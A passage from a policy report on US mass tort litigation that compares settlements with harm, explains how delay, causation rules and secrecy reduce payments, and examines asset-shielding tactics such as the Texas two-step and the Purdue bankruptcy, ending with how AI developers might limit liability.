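Dividing payments by deaths gives a rough idea of how far payments fell short of the harm. By 2002 asbestos claimants had received $49 billion before paying their lawyers. That is about $157,000 for each cancer death that Nicholson projected up to 2004, although most claimants did not have cancer. The tobacco settlements come to roughly $20,000 for each American killed by smoking over the 25 years of payments. For Vioxx, David Graham of the Food and Drug Administration told the Senate in 2004 that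 30% to 40% of the extra heart cases were probably fatal, so the settlement with users comes to between $87,000 and $184,000 per death. The opioid settlements come to about $195,000 for each death involving a prescription opioid. In all four cases the payment per death was less than 2% of the roughly $10 million at which American regulators value a life.

The comparison is unfair to the companies in some respects. Courts never award the regulators' figure, many smokers knew the risk, and street dealers share the blame for some of the prescription overdoses. If Johns-Manville's study was right, the asbestos payments were nearer $900,000 per death, but that is still only 9% of the regulators' figure.

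BP, by contrast, paid about $65 billion in total, which covered the clean-up, fines and lost business as well as damage to nature. Economists who surveyed American households for the government valued the damage to nature at $17.2 billion. Eight weeks after the rig exploded, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a compensation fund. Tort law only partly explains these payments. A 1990 statute made BP strictly liable for the spill, though it capped damages other than clean-up costs at $75 million unless the company was grossly negligent. BP waived the cap while the president was pressing it to pay, and much of the later money went to government penalties.

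BP paid much less for harms that were hard to trace to the spill. Thousands of people who had cleaned up the oil or lived along the coast said it made them ill. Most of those paid under BP's medical settlement received no more than $1,300 each, and courts dismissed many later lawsuits because plaintiffs could not prove the spill caused their illness.

### What a late payment is worth

A company that can earn 8% a year needs to invest only $1.46 billion today to cover a $10 billion payment in 25 years. If there is only an even chance that it will have to pay, the expected cost today is half that, about $730 million.

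A company certain to pay at once for a $10 billion accident would take the $30 million precaution, because it cuts the company's expected liability by $50 million. If the company instead expects a 50% chance of paying 25 years later, the precaution saves it less than $4 million, so it would skip the precaution even at a cost of $5 million.

Inflation partly offsets the effect of delay, because juries award damages in prices at the time of trial. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, harm of $10 billion in today's money leads to a payment of $18.5 billion in 25 years, which is worth $2.7 billion today. Interest from the date of the injury would make up for the rest of the delay, but many states allow it only from the date of the lawsuit or later.

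Society also has some reason to discount the harm from a slow disease, because that harm is delayed too. But American regulators have long used a discount rate of only 3%. At that rate, deaths valued at $10 billion in 25 years count as $4.8 billion today, so a company using 8% gives them less than a third of the weight that a regulator would.

At a discount rate of 8% a year, a dollar that Merck paid in 2007 was worth 58 cents in 2000, when its own trial found about four times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on another painkiller. A dollar from the 1998 tobacco settlement was worth 3 cents in 1953, and a dollar from the Manville asbestos trust, set up in 1988 (Lederer 2005, Senate testimony), was worth less than 2 cents in 1935. The discount is largest in the early years, when a warning or a redesign could prevent the most harm, and shrinks as the lawsuits come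 nearer.

Instalments add to the delay. Bayer will pay its $7.25 billion over a period of up to 21 years. That total would be worth about $3.5 billion today if the instalments were equal, and more if the early ones were larger. The National Association of Counties' *Brief History of the $26 Billion Settlement* describes an 18-year deal between opioid companies and state and local governments, with much of the money paid early. Arizona will receive some of its opioid money as late as fiscal year 2041, according to the state's Joint Legislative Budget Committee.

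### Victims who never collect

A plaintiff normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness. Suppose 100 people in a region would develop a certain cancer anyway, and a company's chemical causes another 50 cases. For each of the 150 patients, the chance that the chemical caused the cancer is one in three. If they have no other evidence, none of them can win, and the company pays nothing for the 50 cancers it caused. If the chemical caused 150 extra cases instead, the chance would be 60% for each of the 250 patients. All of them could win, and the company would pay for all 250 cancers, including the 100 it did not cause. The rule is therefore hardest on people harmed by products that modestly raise the risk of a common disease.

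Asbestos is the only established cause of mesothelioma, so victims can usually show what made them ill. But many asbestos workers also smoked, and RAND found that defendants often blamed smoking for a worker's lung cancer. Vioxx users had a similar problem because heart attacks are common among older people who never took the drug. Merck, which made Vioxx, won most of the cases that went to trial. Its settlement covered only people who had suffered a heart attack or stroke, had received at least 30 pills and had probably taken one in the two weeks before it.

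Time limits shut out other victims. States usually give an injured person a year or two to sue, and in the early asbestos cases many courts counted from the worker's first exposure. Asbestos diseases typically take 20 to 40 years to appear, so the deadline had passed before the worker became ill. Most states later counted from when workers learned, or should have learned, of the injury.

The change meant that a worker whose X-ray showed scarring around the lungs had to sue soon afterwards, even if he felt well. Under the traditional rule he could sue only once, so a claim for the scarring ruled out a later claim for cancer. RAND found that people without cancer were bringing more than 90% of new asbestos claims by around 2000. Companies were paying people who were not yet sick, and their money might run out before others became seriously ill. Some courts now let workers file a claim and leave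 it inactive until they become ill.

Many people with good claims never make them. In a follow-up to the Harvard study of New York hospitals, fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed a malpractice claim. About 47,000 people made claims over Vioxx, at most about half the number Graham and his colleagues thought the drug had harmed.

In the opioid cases, most of the money goes to state and local governments, which sued over what the epidemic cost them. Purdue made OxyContin, the painkiller that many people blame for starting the epidemic. The Associated Press (2026) reports that a person harmed by Purdue's pills can expect at most about $16,000, and that the other major settlements pay individual victims nothing.

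### Who ends up paying

Claimants kept about $30 billion of the roughly $70 billion spent on asbestos litigation up to 2002, or 42 cents of each dollar (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005, *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*). Another 27 cents went to claimants' lawyers and other expenses, and the companies and insurers spent the remaining 31 cents on their own defence.

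These costs matter more for compensation than for deterrence. A company cares what a lawsuit costs, whoever receives the money, so the 58 cents of each dollar that never reached victims still gave it a reason to avoid being sued. But insured companies did not bear the whole cost. AM Best's *Best's Special Report* projects that insurers' own losses from asbestos will eventually reach $100 billion.

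The money also came increasingly from companies with little responsibility for the harm. As the main asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers looked for other defendants, and by 2002 they had named at least 8,400, in most American industries. Carroll and colleagues point out that executives have no reason to change their behaviour if they believe it has little to do with whether they are sued.

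The opioid settlements only partly fit Ball's prediction that solvent companies would pay for harm that others mainly caused. Purdue and its owners will provide at least $7.4 billion, about an eighth of the total, while drug distributors, pharmacies and other manufacturers pay most of the rest. But the distributors had a legal duty to report suspicious orders, and the governments suing them argued that they shipped huge numbers of pills to small towns without doing so. How much of the harm the distributors caused remains in dispute.

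Victims also accept less in return for certainty. In the Roundup settlement, farm and landscaping workers with long exposure who developed an aggressive cancer before age 60 will receive $165,000 on average, and people diagnosed at 78 or later will receive $10,000. Juries awarded far more to plaintiffs who won, including $2.1 billion in one Georgia case, but other juries sided with Bayer. Part of the difference is therefore a reasonable discount for avoiding the risk of losing at trial.

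Unusually for a mass tort, the settlement is a class action, and it binds people who used Roundup before February 2026 and have not yet become ill. Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Court Nod for $7.25 Billion Roundup Settlement* (2026) reports that they had until 4 June to opt out, three weeks before the Supreme Court removed one of their main arguments. Gerson Smoger, a lawyer who objected to the deal, said it denied future patients any chance of punitive damages while Roundup stayed on the market. The judge thought the payments were fair, partly because Bayer might have filed for bankruptcy if he had rejected them.

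Some companies recover the money by raising prices. On the day the states signed the tobacco agreement, the biggest manufacturers raised the wholesale price of a pack by 45 cents. Americans were then buying more than 20 billion packs a year, so the increase brought in at least $9 billion a year, close to the average annual payment under all the settlements. The annual payments depended on how many cigarettes the companies sold, so they worked much like a tax on smoking.

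The payments were for decades of past deception, but smokers, including many of those deceived, covered most of them through higher prices. Higher prices do discourage smoking, and economists who favour strict liability want a product's price to reflect its harm. Still, the agreement probably did more to raise the price of smoking than to deter other companies from misleading their customers.

### When federal law overrides the claim

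John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label did not warn of cancer. On 25 June 2026, seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* that federal law barred his claim.

Pesticide manufacturers must use the label that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves for each product. Federal pesticide law also bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved a label without a cancer warning. The majority reasoned that a state could not make Monsanto pay for using the label that federal law required.

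Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. She pointed out that the same federal law forbids a label that omits a necessary warning, even if the EPA has approved it. In 1999 the agency approved a label for a Roundup product, then found that the product could leak onto users and fined Monsanto for failing to warn them. She thought Durnell's lawsuit enforced the same duty. She also argued that such suits encourage manufacturers to look for evidence that their products cause injuries, the opposite of the effect Ramakrishnan fears. Neither effect would show in Monsanto's label now, since the company cannot change it without the EPA's approval.

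People can still sue over Roundup's design, or for negligence or fraud, but in October 2026 a Missouri jury rejected a case based on those claims. The law firm Dechert expects the Court's reasoning to extend to other products whose federal laws contain similar wording, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. Prescription drugs are different. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a lawsuit over a missing warning, partly because drug companies can strengthen a warning before the regulator approves the change.

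Whether the decision widens the gap between payment and harm depends on whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with the EPA that it is not, though a federal appeals court threw out part of the EPA's 2020 review. If the regulators are right, Bayer has promised up to $23 billion for cancers that its product did not cause. That would be the kind of overpayment Ball worries about, and the Supreme Court stopped it from growing. If the regulators are wrong, the ruling lets an agency's mistake block the victims' best claim. Weil's savings clause is meant to prevent that in AI law.

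The lawsuits led Bayer to change Roundup, but they did not settle the science on glyphosate. Many of the roughly 200,000 claims came from people who had used Roundup at home, and Bayer removed glyphosate from the versions it sells to households. It kept selling glyphosate to farmers, though Lieb reports that litigation costs led it to consider leaving that market too.

### What the lawsuits uncovered

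A plaintiff's lawyers can demand a company's internal files, which often show what it knew and when. This is how the warnings in the table became public. In the 1970s, lawyers for asbestos victims obtained letters from 1935 in which the president of one manufacturer told a lawyer at Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The letters helped plaintiffs by showing that companies had hidden the danger from their own workers.

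The tobacco cases produced far more. Minnesota's lawsuit forced the companies to hand over millions of pages, and the 1998 settlements required them to put the documents online. The University of California, San Francisco, now holds more than 14 million tobacco documents. They include an R.J. Reynolds chemist's 1953 review of the evidence linking smoking to cancer, and a 1963 memo in which Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department used the files in its own case, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco.

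In the opioid litigation, Judge Polster kept a federal database of painkiller shipments secret until newspapers went to court to obtain it and an appeals court overruled him. The data showed that companies had shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills to American pharmacies between 2006 and 2012. Purdue's settlement will also make 30 million documents public.

Researchers have also used the files to correct the scientific record. Documents from the Vioxx cases revealed that Merck had drafted studies published under the names of academic scientists. In 2025 a toxicology journal retracted an influential review that had found glyphosate safe, partly because emails from the Roundup litigation suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write it.

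These disclosures helped regulators and later plaintiffs, but they came after most of the harm. Cigarette companies had spent 45 years selling a product they knew was dangerous by the time the archive opened. DuPont's workshops on what not to put in writing suggest that part of the lesson other companies took was to leave less evidence.

### What settlements kept hidden

A company that settles early can also pay claimants to keep the case secret. Suppose a defect injures 1,000 people, and each claim is worth $1 million. If the first case becomes public, 500 victims sue and the company pays $500 million. If it stays secret, only 100 victims find a lawyer. The company can pay each of them twice what the claim is worth and still save $300 million. These claimants and their lawyers do better too, so nobody in the negotiation has a reason to object. The other 900 victims get nothing, and people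 still using the product do not learn of the danger.

During the 1990s the tyre maker Firestone settled many lawsuits over tyres whose tread came apart at speed, often on terms that kept the evidence confidential. The federal regulator did not open an investigation until 2000, after a Houston television station reported on the crashes. Regulators eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Congress responded by requiring vehicle and tyre manufacturers to report deaths and injury claims to the regulator, including claims they had settled.

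West Virginia sued Purdue in 2001, when most Americans had not heard of OxyContin, and the state's lawyers collected evidence of how the company was selling the drug. The state settled in 2004 for $10 million, and the evidence remained sealed. Years later, other governments had to assemble much of the same case. Nobody can say how many deaths publishing the evidence earlier would have prevented, because newspapers and federal prosecutors were already investigating Purdue.

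Estimates of how common secrecy is depend on what is counted. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, found in 2004 that judges had sealed the settlement in fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases, and that the original complaint was nearly always public. That figure excludes private agreements that nobody files with a court. A 2019 Reuters investigation looked only at the largest federal groups of product cases from the previous 20 years, where people outside the lawsuit are most at risk, and found that judges had sealed evidence about health and safety in about half of them.

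Confidentiality protects trade secrets and medical records, and some victims want it. Companies may also hand over files more readily if they know the files will stay private. Judges could protect these interests without sealing evidence of a continuing danger, and Florida has had a law against sealing evidence of public hazards since 1990.

Lawsuits are still needed even when companies must report possible defects to a regulator. General Motors sent the regulator the reports that Congress had required after the Firestone deaths, including claims about small cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The regulator twice considered investigating and declined both times. In 2013 a lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, a Georgia nurse who had died in one of the cars, discovered that GM had changed the switch years before without changing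 the part number. GM settled with the family that September on confidential terms. Five months later it began recalling the cars, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

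## Can companies move their assets out of reach?

Some companies respond to mass tort claims by separating the claims from the money that could pay them. They can do this through ordinary corporate structure, without a judge's approval. Bankruptcy can protect them more fully, but only if a court agrees.

### Leaving the risk in a subsidiary

Most large companies are groups of legally separate companies. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a parent company is a shareholder in its subsidiaries. If a subsidiary with $50 million in assets does $500 million of harm, its victims can normally collect no more than $50 million, however rich the parent is. A court can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay, but judges rarely do so unless the parent abused the separation, for example to commit fraud. Victims can also sue the parent for something it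 did itself.

Federal law makes the operator of a polluting plant pay to clean it up. By the 1990s, some federal appeals courts treated a parent company as an operator if it took an active part in its subsidiary's affairs, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A parent now pays only if a court pierces the corporate veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting plant, for instance by having its own staff manage the waste.

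Two finance professors, Akey and Appel, used the ruling to study how companies behave when the law gives parent companies more protection. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), they compared the toxic emissions that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency before and after 1998, for subsidiaries in places where the ruling had strengthened the parent's protection and for subsidiaries elsewhere. Emissions rose by 5% to 9% in the first group relative to the second. The increase did not seem to come from higher production. The subsidiaries were investing less in abatement, meaning equipment and processes that reduce pollution.

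This study is better evidence about deterrence than any of the bankruptcy cases because it covers many companies and measures their precautions. However, it relies on emissions that the plants reported themselves, and it covers only routine pollution and liability for cleanup costs. The effect was also fairly small. Most companies kept controlling pollution after their parents were better protected from liability, perhaps because regulators were still watching and the subsidiaries still had assets to lose.

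### Johns-Manville and the asbestos trusts

Under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, a company keeps operating while it negotiates a plan to pay its creditors. An "automatic stay" halts lawsuits against the company as soon as it files. Tort victims become creditors and vote on the plan. If the judge confirms the plan, it binds even those who voted against it.

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its bills, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected asbestos claims to cost some $2 billion, more than its net worth. Many of the people it had exposed were not yet ill, so nobody could list all the creditors. The reorganization plan therefore set up a trust, sent every present and future asbestos claim to it, and barred claimants from suing the company.

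The Manville trust received cash, insurance money, a share of profits and a large block of stock. It came to own more than three-quarters of Manville and sold that stake when Berkshire Hathaway bought the company in 2001. Manville's old shareholders lost most of the company to the people it had injured, so Manville had not put its assets out of reach.

Those people still collected little. The trust opened in 1988, six years after the filing. At first it paid claims in full as they arrived, and within about two years it had nearly run out of cash. After a reorganisation in 1995 it paid 10% of what it judged a claim to be worth, and it later cut the share to around 5%. At that rate it pays $17,500 on a typical mesothelioma claim, which it values at $350,000.

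In 1994 Congress wrote the Manville arrangement into law as section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code, which applies only to asbestos. At least 75% of the claimants who vote must accept the plan. The judge must appoint someone to represent future claimants, and the trust must treat present and future claims similarly. The trust must also have the right to take a majority of the shares in the company or a related one if certain things go wrong. In return, the court can also protect the company's parent and insurers from asbestos suits.

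A trust that has $500 million and expects claims worth $2 billion pays 25% of each claim's value, and adjusts that share as its forecast changes. A 2010 RAND survey of the largest trusts found a median share of 25%, with a range from 1.1% to 100%. These figures understate what many victims receive in total, since most worked with several companies' products and can claim from several trusts and sue companies that are still solvent.

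### The Texas two-step

Chapter 11 is unpleasant for a healthy company. Managers have to open their books and accept a judge's supervision, and customers and lenders take fright. *Bankruptcy v. Multidistrict Litigation for Mass Torts*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains that this kept most solvent companies away until they found the Texas two-step. It works as follows:

1. The company becomes a Texas company and splits in two under a state law that lets it choose which half gets each asset and debt. One half takes the business. The other takes the tort claims, along with a funding agreement, which is a promise by the first half to pay them up to some limit.
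2. The half with the claims moves to a state where the bankruptcy courts look favourable and files for Chapter 11, which halts the lawsuits against it.
3. It asks the judge to protect the half with the business as well, so that nobody can sue either of them.
4. It offers claimants a trust. Since it has no real business to disrupt, it can wait years for them to accept.

Creditors can undo a fraudulent transfer, which includes transferring assets for less than they are worth and leaving too little to pay debts. The company cites the funding agreement in its defense, but whether that defense is sufficient remains unsettled. In the six-year-old bankruptcy of DBMP, which holds the asbestos claims against the building-products maker CertainTeed, a judge has ordered a trial on whether the split was a fraudulent transfer, according to ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value*.

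Georgia-Pacific, which once sold asbestos building products, did the first two-step in 2017. It put the claims into a new company, Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in Charlotte, North Carolina. Judges in that region will dismiss a bankruptcy for bad faith only if the filing was dishonest and the reorganisation is hopeless, and it is hard to show that a reorganisation is hopeless when a rich former parent is backing the company. The Charlotte court extended the stay to Georgia-Pacific, and the federal appeals court for the region, the Fourth Circuit, upheld that order in 2023. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit also ruled that bankruptcy courts have jurisdiction over a solvent company's case (Bloomberg Law's *Bestwall Defeats Asbestos Claimants Appeal to End Bankruptcy* (2025)), and the Supreme Court declined to review the matter on 1 June 2026.

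Nine years after Bestwall filed for bankruptcy, claimants have still not voted on a plan. The 24th continued hearing on the disclosure statement, which creditors must have before they can vote, was listed for 20 August 2026 (US Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of North Carolina, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Bestwall Asbestos Claimants Move to Appoint Bankruptcy Trustee* (2026) reports that some mesothelioma patients asked in February for an independent trustee to take over, complaining that Bestwall had shown "zero interest" in a plan to pay them. The judge refused (Weston, 2026, *North Carolina corporate legal battle takes significant turn*). On 24 August the parties agreed to pause the dispute over how much the claims are worth and to try to file the terms of an agreed plan by 1 December, according to the docket tracker ElevenFlo (2026). Most people with mesothelioma die within two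 years of diagnosis, so few of those who had claims in 2017 are likely to still be alive.

### Johnson & Johnson's three attempts

Johnson & Johnson faced about 38,000 lawsuits over ovarian cancer when it used the two-step in October 2021. The women who sued said asbestos had contaminated its talcum powder, which the company denies. Its new subsidiary, LTL Management, also filed for bankruptcy in Charlotte, but the judge there sent the case to New Jersey, where Johnson & Johnson has its headquarters and where courts follow the precedents of a different appeals court, the Third Circuit.

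The Third Circuit ordered LTL's bankruptcy case dismissed in January 2023. LTL could call on Johnson & Johnson and its consumer business for at least $61.5 billion, so it was not in financial distress and had no valid reason to be in bankruptcy. Under this ruling, a generous funding agreement defeats the charge of fraudulent transfer but also shows that the new company can pay its debts, which can get its bankruptcy dismissed. LTL refiled about two hours after the first case ended, with a smaller agreement, and a judge dismissed that case in July 2023.

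Johnson & Johnson made its third attempt in Texas. It created Red River Talc and asked claimants to vote on a plan before the new company filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. The judge rejected the plan in March 2025 because of serious flaws in the voting and legal obstacles to confirming it. Johnson & Johnson decided not to appeal and went back to fighting the lawsuits in the ordinary courts.

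Johnson & Johnson's offers rose as the bankruptcies failed, from $2 billion in the first case to $8.9 billion in the second and about $9 billion in the third. The claimants' position then weakened in July 2026, when a federal judge cast doubt on about 69,000 claims because the plaintiffs' witnesses had not directly linked the talc powder to cancer (Claims Journal's *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer* (2026)). Within days the two sides announced a $5.5 billion deal (ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (2026)). It takes effect only if at least 95% of the remaining claimants join. Johnson & Johnson would pay no more than $3 billion in 2027 and nothing further until 2028.

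The $9 billion plan and the $5.5 billion deal may not cover the same claims. Even so, some of the women who opposed the bankruptcy will probably receive less than it offered them. Most of the drop in value seems to reflect the evidence on causation, which would have mattered less in a bankruptcy, where claims are usually paid without a trial.

### 3M and its earplug unit

3M tried a simpler version. It didn't need to split itself because it already owned Aearo, the subsidiary that had developed the earplugs soldiers blamed for their hearing loss. Aearo filed for bankruptcy in Indianapolis in July 2022. 3M set aside $1 billion for the claims and promised more if that proved too little. After losing most of the test trials, 3M called the multidistrict litigation "broken beyond repair".

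A month later, the bankruptcy judge refused to extend the stay to 3M, which removed most of the benefit because soldiers could go on suing the parent. In June 2023 he dismissed the case, finding that Aearo was financially healthy and had 3M's financial backing. That August, 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion, six times what it had first set aside. More than 99% of claimants accepted, which ended almost all of the litigation.

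### DuPont and Chemours

A company can also move the business that carries the liabilities into a new company and give the new company's shares to its own shareholders. This is called a spin-off, and it doesn't require a bankruptcy filing, a judge's approval, or a vote by claimants. DuPont did this in July 2015 with the division that had made Teflon. The new company, Chemours, promised to cover DuPont's costs from past pollution, including the C8 lawsuits. It also borrowed heavily and paid DuPont about $3.9 billion as part of the separation.

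Victims could still sue DuPont after the spin-off, which only determined which company would pay. If Chemours had failed, its promise to cover DuPont's liabilities would have been worth little, but DuPont would still have been liable for its own conduct. When the two companies settled the 3,500 injury suits in 2017, each paid half. Chemours sued DuPont in 2019, alleging that DuPont had estimated the maximum cost of those suits at $128 million, less than a fifth of the actual settlement.

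A Delaware court sent that dispute to private arbitration. In 2021 Chemours, DuPont and Corteva, another company split off from the old DuPont, agreed to share up to $4 billion of future costs. State governments meanwhile argued that DuPont's reorganisations were fraudulent transfers. The three companies agreed in 2023 to pay $1.185 billion to American water suppliers, and in 2025 they settled with New Jersey, partly through payments over 25 years. The spin-off did not free DuPont from these costs, but it split a company with ample assets into several that could dispute who owed what.

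### The Sackler family

Purdue's owners, the Sacklers, tried to protect themselves rather than the company. Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and regulators about OxyContin. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Sacklers took less than 15% of Purdue's revenue each year before the plea and as much as 70% afterwards. Between 2008 and 2016 they withdrew about $11 billion, which reduced the company's total assets by 75%. Much of the $11 billion went to taxes.

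Limited liability protected the Sacklers as shareholders of Purdue, but some of them had also been directors or executives, and victims and states were suing them for what they did in those roles. When Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, the family offered to contribute to its bankruptcy plan in return for a third-party release, an order that frees people who are not themselves bankrupt from claims. They eventually offered up to $6 billion. The release would have ended every opioid claim against them, including fraud claims and the claims of people who objected.

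The Supreme Court rejected the Sacklers' release in June 2024 by five votes to four. Bankruptcy law lists what a plan may contain and ends the list with "any other appropriate provision". Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, read that phrase as limited by the earlier items, which all concern the bankrupt company and its creditors. He noted that a debtor must normally give up nearly everything it has to get a release, which the Sacklers had not done, and that Congress had allowed releases of this kind only for asbestos. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought victims would lose the settlement money. Most of those who voted on the plan had supported it, and individual lawsuits against the family might have left most victims with nothing.

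The victims did not lose the money, because states negotiated a new deal in which the Sacklers pay between $6.5 billion and $7 billion, and people who do not agree to release the family from claims can still sue. The deal took effect on 1 May 2026 (Purdue Pharma, *Notice of Plan Effectiveness*, 2026). The family paid more than $1.5 billion that day and owes about $1.4 billion more by May 2029, with the rest due later (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid*, 2026).

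Individual victims will share up to $865 million, about 12% of the total (Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*). About 40% of their claims had failed by the time the plan took effect, so many victims will get nothing, according to a Reuters review cited in NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor*. Appeals against the plan are pending, and ElevenFlo's *Purdue Pharma* also lists an open contempt proceeding against Richard Sackler, the company's former president.

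### Do victims do better in bankruptcy?

*Bankruptcy by Another Name* (Casey and Macey, 2024) defends these bankruptcies as a fairer way to pay victims. In ordinary litigation, what a victim receives depends on when the illness appears, the victim's state and the jury. In the talc litigation against Johnson & Johnson, for example, a California jury awarded $966 million to one woman's family in October 2025, while a Massachusetts jury awarded $1.9 million in another mesothelioma case (Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*). The company won most of the cases that went to trial.

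Bankruptcy brings all the claims into one court, where claimants vote and someone represents people who are not yet ill. A plan can also bind holdouts, who might otherwise block a deal by demanding more than everyone else. Companies will pay extra for a final settlement, so in principle both sides can gain. Casey and Macey also think the Third Circuit was wrong to require imminent financial distress before a company can file, because a company that has to wait until it is nearly ruined may already have spent its money on the first people to sue.

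Critics answer that solvent companies file for bankruptcy to pay less. *Against Bankruptcy* (Gluck, Burch and Zimmerman, 2024) objects that the defendant chooses the court and shuts off the tort process before anyone has established what the company did. Bankruptcy judges examine a company's finances more than its conduct, so fewer internal files of the kind that drove the tobacco and opioid cases come out. Claims also tend to be paid without being tested, which can overpay weak claims and underpay strong ones.

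The *California Law Review* article argues against Casey and Macey but grants their premise that bankruptcy is acceptable if it leaves victims no worse off. The dispute is then about who gains from ending all the claims for good. In multidistrict litigation, the plaintiffs' lawyers can bundle the claims and charge the company for closing them all at once. In a two-step, the company does the bundling, and it can wait longer than the claimants can. Large groups of claimants have fought every two-step so far, which suggests that they expect to do worse in one, though their lawyers may simply expect higher fees elsewhere.

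When the company can pay, most of the record favours the critics. 3M and the Sacklers both paid more after courts ruled against them. The talc litigation is less clear, since the last bankruptcy offer now looks better than the settlement. Casey and Macey have the better argument for a company like Manville, which probably could not pay. Its first trust paid early claimants in full and left later ones with a small fraction, and section 524(g) was meant to prevent that. But Casey and Macey's argument about fairness to future victims applies only when a company doesn't have enough money to pay everyone, and Georgia-Pacific and Johnson & Johnson did.

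### How much protection the moves buy

In the cases above, courts outside North Carolina dismissed every bankruptcy by a solvent company's subsidiary and struck down the Sacklers' release, but the companies still gained time. Johnson & Johnson's three filings lasted about 28 months in total and kept most talc trials on hold. For a company that can earn 8% a year, delaying a $5.5 billion payment for that long is worth about $900 million. Gluck and colleagues put the lawyers' fees for the first two filings at $178 million. On those figures, a bankruptcy that fails in court can still save a company money.

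The saving from delay is uncertain because claims can keep arriving. Johnson & Johnson faced roughly 76,000 suits by July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026), twice as many as when its subsidiary first filed for bankruptcy, though some of the new suits would have come anyway. Georgia-Pacific has gained much more from delay. At a discount rate of 8% a year, postponing a payment for nine years halves its present cost, unless the sum owed grows.

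Deterrence depends on how much of this a company counts on when it decides how careful to be. In the earlier example, a $30 million precaution saves a company $50 million if it expects to pay for a $10 billion accident in full and at once. A nine-year delay would cut the saving to $25 million, so the company would skip the precaution only if it thought such a delay was more than 80% likely. No company could be that confident of a delay after the Aearo and Johnson & Johnson decisions.

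But few companies expect to pay in full. Suppose a company already expects to pay for only 65% of the harm because of weak evidence and time limits. The precaution then saves it $32.5 million, and a 16% chance of the nine-year delay is enough to make the precaution not worth buying. Moving assets is seldom the main reason a company avoids paying for harm, but it can lead a company that already expects to avoid much of the cost to skip a precaution.

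The bankruptcies cannot have made these companies careless, because Georgia-Pacific stopped selling asbestos products in the 1970s and nobody had tried a two-step before 2017. If the bankruptcies weaken deterrence, they do so for companies that are making decisions now. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the Bestwall case leaves those companies with one region where a solvent subsidiary can stay in bankruptcy for nine years. The chief legal officer of Georgia-Pacific's unit said in June 2026 that it was exploring more bankruptcy filings (Fowler (2026), in *Asbestos Spinoff Battles Bid For Trustee Takeover In Ch. 11*).

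Asset shielding is a problem for Weil's proposal. 3M and Johnson & Johnson turned to bankruptcy because the claims were so large, which suggests that bigger awards lead companies to spend more on protecting their assets. A company that expected punitive damages like those in Weil's clinical trial example would take more care, but its incentive to run the trial through a subsidiary with few assets would also be about 200 times as large.

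### What an AI developer could do

An AI developer could not use section 524(g), which covers only asbestos claims. Without it, a court has much less power to bind people whose injuries have not yet appeared, or to protect a parent company permanently. Under the *Purdue* ruling, a bankruptcy judge also could not release executives and investors from the claims of victims who refused to give them up, as the Sacklers had sought. Executives and investors could still pay for releases from victims who agreed.

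The Texas two-step remains available to AI developers in principle. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, but Georgia-Pacific became a Texas company only shortly before it split. The method suits a solvent developer facing thousands of similar claims over many years, such as suits by people harmed by a chatbot. It would protect a developer much less after a sudden catastrophe. Victims and governments would sue within days, any transfer made after the event would look like an attempt to cheat them, and the harm might exceed everything the developer owned even without a transfer.

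A spin-off would be easier for an AI company than for DuPont because a developer's most valuable assets are model weights, contracts and staff rather than factories. It could copy the weights to a new company in hours and move the staff there within weeks. Creditors could usually challenge the transfer for up to four years, but a judge would have to decide what the weights were worth when they were transferred. Paying out profits, as the Sacklers did, suits developers less because most are still raising money. Their founders can instead get rich by selling their own shares to new investors. This takes nothing out of the company, so creditors would have no transfer to undo.

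Courts have done least to restrict companies from placing the risk in a subsidiary before any harm occurs. A technology group could train or run its most dangerous models through a company with few assets of its own. Outside investors in a developer already have limited liability. But *Bestfoods* suggests that a parent that itself runs the dangerous operation is liable for its own conduct. Frontier models take a group's best engineers and most of its computing power, and its senior executives usually decide when to release them. To get the protection, the group would have to let the subsidiary make those decisions and give up much of its control over its most valuable product.

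## What happens when the harm is larger than the company can pay?

A company can lose no more than its assets, even if it does nothing to shield them, so it has less reason to take care when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk, and then spend too little on running it safely.

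### Assets as a ceiling

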